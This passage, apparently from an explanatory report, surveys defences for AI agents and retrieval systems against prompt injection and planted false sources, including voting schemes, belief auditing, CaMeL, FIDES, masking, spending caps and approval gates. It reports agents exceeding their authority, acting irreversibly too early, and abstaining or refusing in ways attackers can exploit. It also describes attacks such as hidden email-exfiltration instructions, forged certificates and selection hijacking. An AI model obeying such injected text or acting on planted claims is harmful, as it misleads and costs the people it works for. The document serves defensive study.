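A company can't get such a certificate for a live question, because the calculation requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. The certificate also assumes a particular number of planted passages, and the system's settings have to suit that number. In the tests on short written answers, the filter kept a keyword if it appeared in at least 20% of the answers other than "I don't know", or in three answers if that was fewer. In the chair example, eight passages give an answer, so two mentions are enough. The filter would keep both "passed" and "failed", and the model would have to choose between them. A stricter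 filter would remove "passed", but it would also discard more correct keywords on other questions.

Reading each passage separately also makes it harder to answer questions that depend on several passages. If one document gives the chair's test result and another gives the legal limit, neither alone shows whether the chair is legal. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts and answering each separately.

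### Later methods and the limit they share

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but then looks for contradictions. Another model compares the answers in pairs, and a program finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the documents in that group in full, so it loses less detail than it would with keywords. On biographies written by GPT-4o mini, the method scored 80 out of 100 without an attack and 78 with an injection in the top-ranked document, while RobustRAG scored about 61 and 60.

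*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts each combination of passages into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then chooses a combination from the middle of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of all combinations. On one set of questions, with 20% of the passages planted, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and the system answered 71% of the questions correctly.

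*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model that the attacker can't access. It measures how each passage changes that model's internal state when the model reads the question, subtracts the change common to all the passages, and discards the outlying passages.

| Method | What the proof guarantees | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, voting version | The answer can't change | The leading answer's margin among honest passages exceeds the number of planted ones |
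| ReliabilityRAG | The chosen documents very probably include no planted ones, if there are enough documents | At most a fifth of the documents are planted, or just under half if the system detects contradictions perfectly |
| PRA-RAG | The meaning of the combined text shifts by no more than a calculated amount | More than half of the combinations contain no planted passage |
| RAGSentinel | The chosen passages include no planted ones | Fewer than half the passages are planted, and they differ measurably from the honest ones |

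PRA-RAG's condition can be stricter than it looks. Ten passages form 45 pairs, and if three of the passages are planted, only 21 pairs, fewer than half, are clean. So if the system combined passages in pairs, the guarantee wouldn't apply to the chair example, even though a simple vote gets the answer right. The guarantee also limits only the change in meaning, and even a small change could turn "failed" into "passed".

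Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the second model's internal state that the attacker can't easily erase. But their filter only measures how far each passage is from the majority, so if six of the ten passages were planted, the four genuine ones could become the outliers.

Every defence based on voting or consensus assumes a limit on how much of the evidence the adversary controls. Weighting the sources changes that limit from a number of passages to a share of the total weight. Suppose each passage counts for 0.9 times as much as the one ranked just above it. Six planted passages at the bottom of a list of ten then carry 47% of the weight and lose to the four truthful ones. But four planted passages at the top carry 53% and outweigh the other six, so the adversary needs high search rankings rather than many pages.

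The limit is more plausible for a popular question than for an obscure one, such as the fire rating of a little-known chair. Honest sources can also be wrong together, for example when ten dealers copy the same outdated product sheet. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found such shared errors among agents that voted on how real events had turned out. Unanimous wrong answers made up a substantial share of the mistakes, and voting could not distinguish them from unanimous right ones.

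### Abstaining when sources conflict

If a vote splits five to three, reporting only the majority answer hides the disagreement. The agents in the prediction-market study had to answer yes or no even when the evidence was missing, and the study proposes letting them abstain. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instead instructs models to give the best-supported answer and describe the conflict when documents disagree, and not to abstain because of the disagreement alone.

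The better rule depends on how the answer will be used. If the manager only wants to know what people say about the chair, an answer that describes the conflict is more useful than none. If the agent is about to pay €45,000, it should report the conflict and wait. But outsiders can easily block an agent that stops at every contradiction. Tan and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a single planted document made a system refuse to answer a question. A competitor could use such a document to keep the purchasing agent from ever buying the supplier's good chairs.

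Agents are not yet good at judging when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline or ask for clarification in the other. In one task where the agent should stop, the data in a file gave 2024 as the approved version, but an official registry gave 2025. An agent scored only if it handled both tasks in a pair correctly, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero.

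The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Conflicting evidence was only one of eight reasons for stopping, and developers have since released newer models. How good a model was at completing tasks had little to do with how well it knew when to stop. Some agents also recognised the problem too late, for example by cancelling a flight before discovering that there was no suitable replacement. The purchasing agent should therefore look for conflicts before it pays, because telling the manager about them afterwards won't recover the money.

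### Auditable belief updates

In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that systems of several agents should check and log changes to what the agents believe, as well as what they do. They use "belief" for a stored commitment that rests on evidence and guides later actions, without claiming that models have humanlike beliefs. Their system, EB-MAS, logs how strong each belief is, how uncertain, what evidence supports it, how reliable the source is, and how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. Each update has to answer several questions:

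- What changed, and what evidence supports the change?
- Is the source reliable, and is it independent of the other sources?
- Does the message rely on pressure, such as urgency, appeals to authority or repetition?
- Should the agent keep the new belief and pass it on to other agents?

A language model first turns an incoming message into a proposed update with its supporting evidence. Software then checks details such as the sender, timestamps and signatures, and traces each source back to its origin. Sources with the same origin count as shared evidence. Finally, the system accepts the update, reduces it, holds it for further checks or rejects it, and logs the decision. The largest change it allows in the strength of a belief is

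*B* = η × *Q* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*)

Here *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the claim, *r* is the pressure in the message, and η sets the overall scale. Suppose η is 1, *Q* is 0.5, *u* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.2. Then *B* is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. If a supplier's message would raise the agent's belief in the chair's safety from 0.3 to 0.9, the system lets it rise only to 0.54.

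Oddly, this formula permits a smaller change when uncertainty is greater. An agent that knows almost nothing about a chair could therefore learn very little from even a good test report, although that is when new evidence should matter most.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype with an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an older model. Each case had four rounds, in which the agent received either harmful updates or legitimate ones, including corrections.

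| Defence | Harmful updates accepted, of 240 | Legitimate updates blocked, of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier based on provenance | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without two of its checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

One of the two missing checks looks for shared origins, and the other looks for beliefs that grow beyond their evidence through many small steps. Without them, EB-MAS was no better than no defence. However, the researchers built the attacks around these weaknesses, so the perfect score shows that the checks work as intended, but not that the system would stop other attacks. In a separate test, EB-MAS blocked all 400 attacks made through tools and memory, but so did a simple list of trusted tools.

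The researchers have not yet tested the system against forged provenance or corrupted registries, which a real attacker would probably try. For example, the supplier could set up two review sites that look unrelated, so that its pages seem to have separate origins.

### New claims and the cost of checking

Checks that rely on agreement between sources can also reject the truth. Suppose the laboratory withdraws the chair's fire-safety certificate this morning, while ten older pages still list it as valid. A majority vote would wrongly treat the certificate as valid. Preferring the newest source would fix this case, but attackers could exploit that rule too. Tan and colleagues describe an attack that presents the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest news, and Xiang and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate timestamps.

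A source with authority over a claim should outweigh any number of sources without it. For example, a laboratory decides whether its own certificates are valid, so its register should count for more than all the dealers' websites combined. But someone has to decide in advance which source has that authority, and many claims, such as how long a chair will last, have no authoritative source.

Checking also takes time and money. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as ordinary retrieval in Xiang and colleagues' tests. With ten documents, ReliabilityRAG needs ten separate answers, up to 45 comparisons and a final answer. Contacting a laboratory may take a day and some of an employee's time.

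Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the average loss it prevents:

(chance that the claim is false) × (chance that the check catches it) × (loss if nobody catches it)

If one fire-safety certificate in a hundred is forged and a call to the laboratory exposes 80% of the forgeries, the call saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × €45,000 = €360 on the order for 300 chairs. On a €60 order for a single stool it would save 48 cents, which is less than the call costs.

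## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Some forgeries will get past every check, so a company also has to limit what a deceived agent can do. Employers do the same when they cap the refunds that a customer support worker can issue. OpenAI compares agents to such workers, and recommends asking what controls would restrict a person in the same job, then applying them to the agent.

### Sources and sinks

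OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to decide where the limits should go. A source is a way for an outsider to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. The purchasing agent's sources include quotes, emails, web pages and stored memories. Its sinks include bank transfers, outgoing emails and changes to the supplier register.

The agent needs most of its sources to do its job, but it has fewer sinks, and the company controls them. For example, the company could let one agent read quotes without access to the bank, and have a separate program pay only invoices that match an approved order.

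OpenAI guards one sink in ChatGPT with a mechanism called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the agent try another way. Because it doesn't have to determine whether the email behind the request was honest, it could stop the restructuring email's harmful step even if the agent fully believed it had authorisation.

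### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which it published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, controls every action in this way. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into two models, only one of which can use tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the newer system works. For the office chairs, it would go like this:

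1. A planning model reads the manager's request and nothing from outside. It writes the plan as a short program: collect the quotes, extract each price and certificate, choose the cheapest certified chair, order 300 and pay.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires reading a quote, the interpreter calls a second model that has no tools. This model returns the value that the plan needs, such as a price, and the planning model never sees the quote.
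4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might allow payments only to accounts in the company's own register and refer all others to the manager.

If a quote contains a hidden instruction to email out the supplier list, the second model may be fooled, but it can't send email, and no step in the plan sends email either.

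The labels correct a weakness in Willison's original proposal. Suppose the plan is to email a document to a colleague whose address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write to the notes could make the second model return a different address, and the agent would send the document there. In CaMeL, the address keeps the label of the notes, so a rule can stop the email.

Willison values CaMeL because it doesn't rely on a model to detect attacks. He argues that catching 99% of attacks is inadequate for security because attackers will search for the other 1%.

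### What the protection costs

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost no attacks had succeeded against CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks, and that CaMeL had still completed many of the tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the security but found a serious drawback. The paper's automated attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, with only the success rate as feedback. The table combines *AutoDojo*'s results for banking, travel and office chat.

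| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | under 1% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | under 1% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | under 1% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL prevented fewer than two successful attacks per hundred attempts and made the agent fail about 30 more ordinary tasks per hundred. On these figures alone, a company using that model would do better without CaMeL. But the 1.8% attack figure comes from a single attacker with six rounds, and CaMeL's guarantee also covers injected commands that nobody has tried yet.

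CaMeL's fixed plan is a bigger problem when the agent can't know all the steps in advance. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks of this kind. For example, a shop might ask the agent to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but that is little evidence that CaMeL is secure, since it didn't finish any tasks. The researchers had told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an older benchmark, require a change of plan, so this weakness mostly didn't show up there.

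*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents in changing environments must be able to revise their plans, and that doing so securely is a central challenge. Suppose an agent tries to place an order and the supplier replies that it now takes orders only through a new website. The reply could be honest or fraudulent. If the agent can't revise its plan, it will fail to order from an honest supplier, but allowing revisions could lead it to a fraudster's site.

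The guarantee also depends on how developers build the system. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that run commands on a computer and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL, but a company still shouldn't assume that a product modelled on CaMeL has the same protection.

### Later designs that track information

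*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time so it can react to what it finds. FIDES tracks whether each piece of data is trusted and who may read it. A result counts as trusted only if all of its inputs were trusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if the manager and the finance department may read a contract, and the manager and a lawyer may read a memo, only the manager may read a summary of both.

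When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it and gives the planning model only a name for it. The planning model can then ask an isolated model a question about the text and restrict the answer to yes or no, so the answer cannot contain a command.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 21 against FIDES without its rules, and none against FIDES with them. Costa and colleagues reached zero after inspecting and discounting three cases that AgentDojo had counted as successes. Across their tests, the cases they discounted included attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's actions. Discounting these is reasonable in a test of control, but such an attack could still show the user a false statement.

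FIDES also completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent. In banking, the share of tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5%, partly because many of the tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent. A stronger model helped, raising the share FIDES completed in travel from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with OpenAI's o1.

ROPE, from 2026, lets a value fill a sensitive field only if the value traces back to the user. In AgentDojo tests by Ma and colleagues, at most about 6% of attacks succeeded against it. It reduced the task completion rate by no more than 7 points on the three models they focus on, but by about 16 points on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Four of the six AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE, so results from another team would be more convincing.

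Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model write out every branch in advance. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. It retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance when it had five attempts at each task, but completed only 28% of the same tasks on a single attempt.

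Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) took a less restrictive approach in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. Their software replaces reviews, comments and other outside content on a web page with labelled placeholders, and the agent can ask an isolated model restricted questions about the hidden content. No attack in their test hijacked the agent. On ten purpose-built websites, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without the software, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

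The masking assumes that each website's owner is honest, and leaves official product descriptions visible. This makes sense for a large marketplace where strangers post reviews. But on a dishonest supplier's own website, the false fire-safety claim would be in the content the agent sees and trusts.

### Why control of commands does not secure truth

All these designs protect the agent's actions more than its beliefs. The argument has four steps:

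1. Outside text can't add a step to the plan.
2. What the agent does depends on the plan and on the data that fill its gaps and select its branches.
3. Outsiders supply some of the data, and the data may be false.
4. The agent can therefore carry out the plan exactly and still do the wrong thing.

If *P* is the plan and *d* the data, the agent performs *P*(*d*). The designs guarantee that

*P*(*d*) ∈ *A* for every *d*

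where *A* is the set of actions that the plan and the rules permit. The manager wants something else:

*P*(*d*) = *P*(*d*\*)

where *d*\* is what the data would be if everyone had told the truth. The guarantee is strong because it holds for all data, true or false. For the same reason, it can't ensure that the agent does what it would have done with true data. The two conditions would coincide if *A* contained only one action, but then the agent would have nothing to decide.

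*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) calls the first property control-flow integrity. It distinguishes this from data-flow integrity, under which untrusted data can neither select a branch nor set the critical details of an action. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated the difference with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Their agent's plan included closing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack.

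The same distinction matters if a dishonest supplier targets the purchasing agent. Suppose the agent runs on CaMeL and the company's register already lists the supplier and its bank account.

| What the supplier tries | What the system checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden order to email out the company's supplier list | The plan has no such step | The attack fails |
| An invoice with an account that isn't in the register | The account's label breaks the payment rule | The interpreter stops and asks the manager |
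| A forged fire-safety certificate | The supplier, account and price all satisfy the rules | The agent buys the chairs and pays €45,000 |

In the last case, the isolated model correctly reports that the quote includes a certificate, and the plan picks the cheapest certified chair. The agent pays the wrong supplier even though it follows the right plan. Restricting the isolated model to yes-or-no answers wouldn't help, because one false "yes" is enough to decide the order.

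The developers acknowledge this limit. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) states that its design does not prevent misinformation or manipulated outcomes. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make their isolated model return an empty summary. Nikolić and colleagues describe "selection hijacking", in which an attacker makes the agent choose the wrong item from a list. They suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel and treating several matches as a sign of tampering. This works if only one item can be correct, but several suppliers may hold genuine certificates.

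The first step of the argument can fail too. When Nikolić and colleagues had a model identify the untrusted parts of a web page, it missed 5.8% of the groups of elements on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. An attacker who can write in one of the missed groups can reach the planning model directly.

An objection to the third step is that labels can also restrict data, for example through a rule that every value affecting a payment must come from a trusted source. If the company accepted certificates only from the laboratory's register, the forgery would fail. This is a good rule, but it works only if the register is correct and someone has chosen it for this purpose. If the company accepted only its own records, the agent could never buy from a new supplier. Labels can guarantee where a value came from but not that it is correct, so the argument still applies when trusted sources are wrong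 and when a decision has to rest on other sources.

### Spending limits, reversible actions and payment details

A company can reduce the damage by making *A* smaller. One way is to specify more in the request. Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent. The attack succeeded 43% of the time when the user had specified everything, 64% when the agent had to look up a detail, such as the payee, in a file or message, and 88% when outside text determined the action itself. The manager could therefore name the supplier and tell the agent to use the account in the register.

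Payment companies are also building limits for agents. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, describes prepaid wallets with a capped budget and single-purpose tokens that replace a buyer's card details and carry spending controls. A cap must apply to the total as well as each payment, since nine payments of €5,000 add up to the same €45,000. It must also cover every payment method. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, asks what a refusal means if an agent can find another route to the same result.

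Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates signed records of what the user authorised. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), one record holds the user's instructions, such as a price limit, a preferred merchant and whether the purchase must be refundable. Another confirms the purchase. These records help settle disputes over whether an agent exceeded its authority. In the forged certificate case, the agent stayed within its authority, so the records would document the bad purchase but not prevent it.

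Requiring a refundable purchase helps more, because the company can then reverse the mistake. The agent could also order one sample chair for €150 and have someone test it before buying the other 299. If the company pays a 10% deposit and the rest after inspection, it can lose at most €4,500 before the inspection. Some other actions can't be reversed. For example, the company can't take back a supplier list once an outsider has read it.

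Confirming payment details separately protects against a different fraud, in which an impostor sends an invoice in a supplier's name. Before paying a new account, an employee calls the supplier on a number from the company's register, not from the invoice. This doesn't catch a dishonest supplier, who will truthfully confirm its own account. An IMF note on agent payments also describes separating the software that decides on a payment from the software that carries it out, so that the second can enforce fixed rules.

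There is little evidence so far of how much fraud these measures prevent when agents make the purchases. But a spending cap that the agent can't change limits the loss, whatever the agent believes.

### What approval can and cannot add

Human approval is usually the last safeguard, but a hijacked agent may write the description that the approver reads. Even accurate requests take time and attention to review. At ten seconds each, 300 requests would take 50 minutes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes some users who had switched approval off because a single session could bring hundreds of requests.

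Repeated approval isn't good evidence that a person trusts an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore infer permission that the person didn't mean to give. CaMeL's developers warn that people may tire of its questions too, and that people must write and maintain its rules. Willison worries about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

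Companies can require human approval only for riskier actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The purchasing agent could request quotes freely and order a sample under a small budget, but would need the manager's approval for the full order. It could never change a supplier's bank details itself.

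This relies on sorting the actions correctly. A €500 payment may look harmless but be a non-refundable deposit that commits the company to 300 chairs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems sometimes failed to catch agents exceeding their authority when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that screening by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both strong security and few interruptions, and that no product in its survey used it.

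### When bounded harm is enough

A company can tolerate some mistakes by its agents. Shops already accept some fraudulent refunds because checking every claim would cost more than it saves. If an agent saves €20,000 a year and its limits keep losses from deception below €5,000, the company is better off using it. The same reasoning applies to agents that book meetings or edit files with reliable backups. For such uses, the argument about control and truth is correct but may not matter much.

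It matters more when one mistake can do very large or permanent harm, as when an agent handles trade secrets or medicines. Small losses can also add up across many users, because a falsehood that fools one company's agent may fool every other agent built on the same model. If 10,000 companies each cap the loss at €500, an attacker could still take €5 million. Each company might reasonably accept its own risk, but a payment provider that serves them all might not accept the total.

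Limits on actions help least with research and advice, where the output is itself a belief. Suppose the manager asks only whether a chair is safe. The agent searches, reads the supplier's forged report and says the chair is safe. It has sent no money, leaked no data and followed its plan. In their basic model, Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so FIDES checks its rules before tool calls but not before the answer. They add that developers can check replies too where that assumption is inappropriate.

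A rule that blocked every answer based on untrusted text would make a research agent almost useless, since most of what it reads comes from strangers. FIDES labels its final answer, and an interface could show that label to the reader. But nearly every answer about the outside world would be labelled "untrusted", and the manager would soon ignore the label. An answer that named the supplier's website as its only source would be more useful, because the manager could ask the laboratory before anyone uses the chairs.
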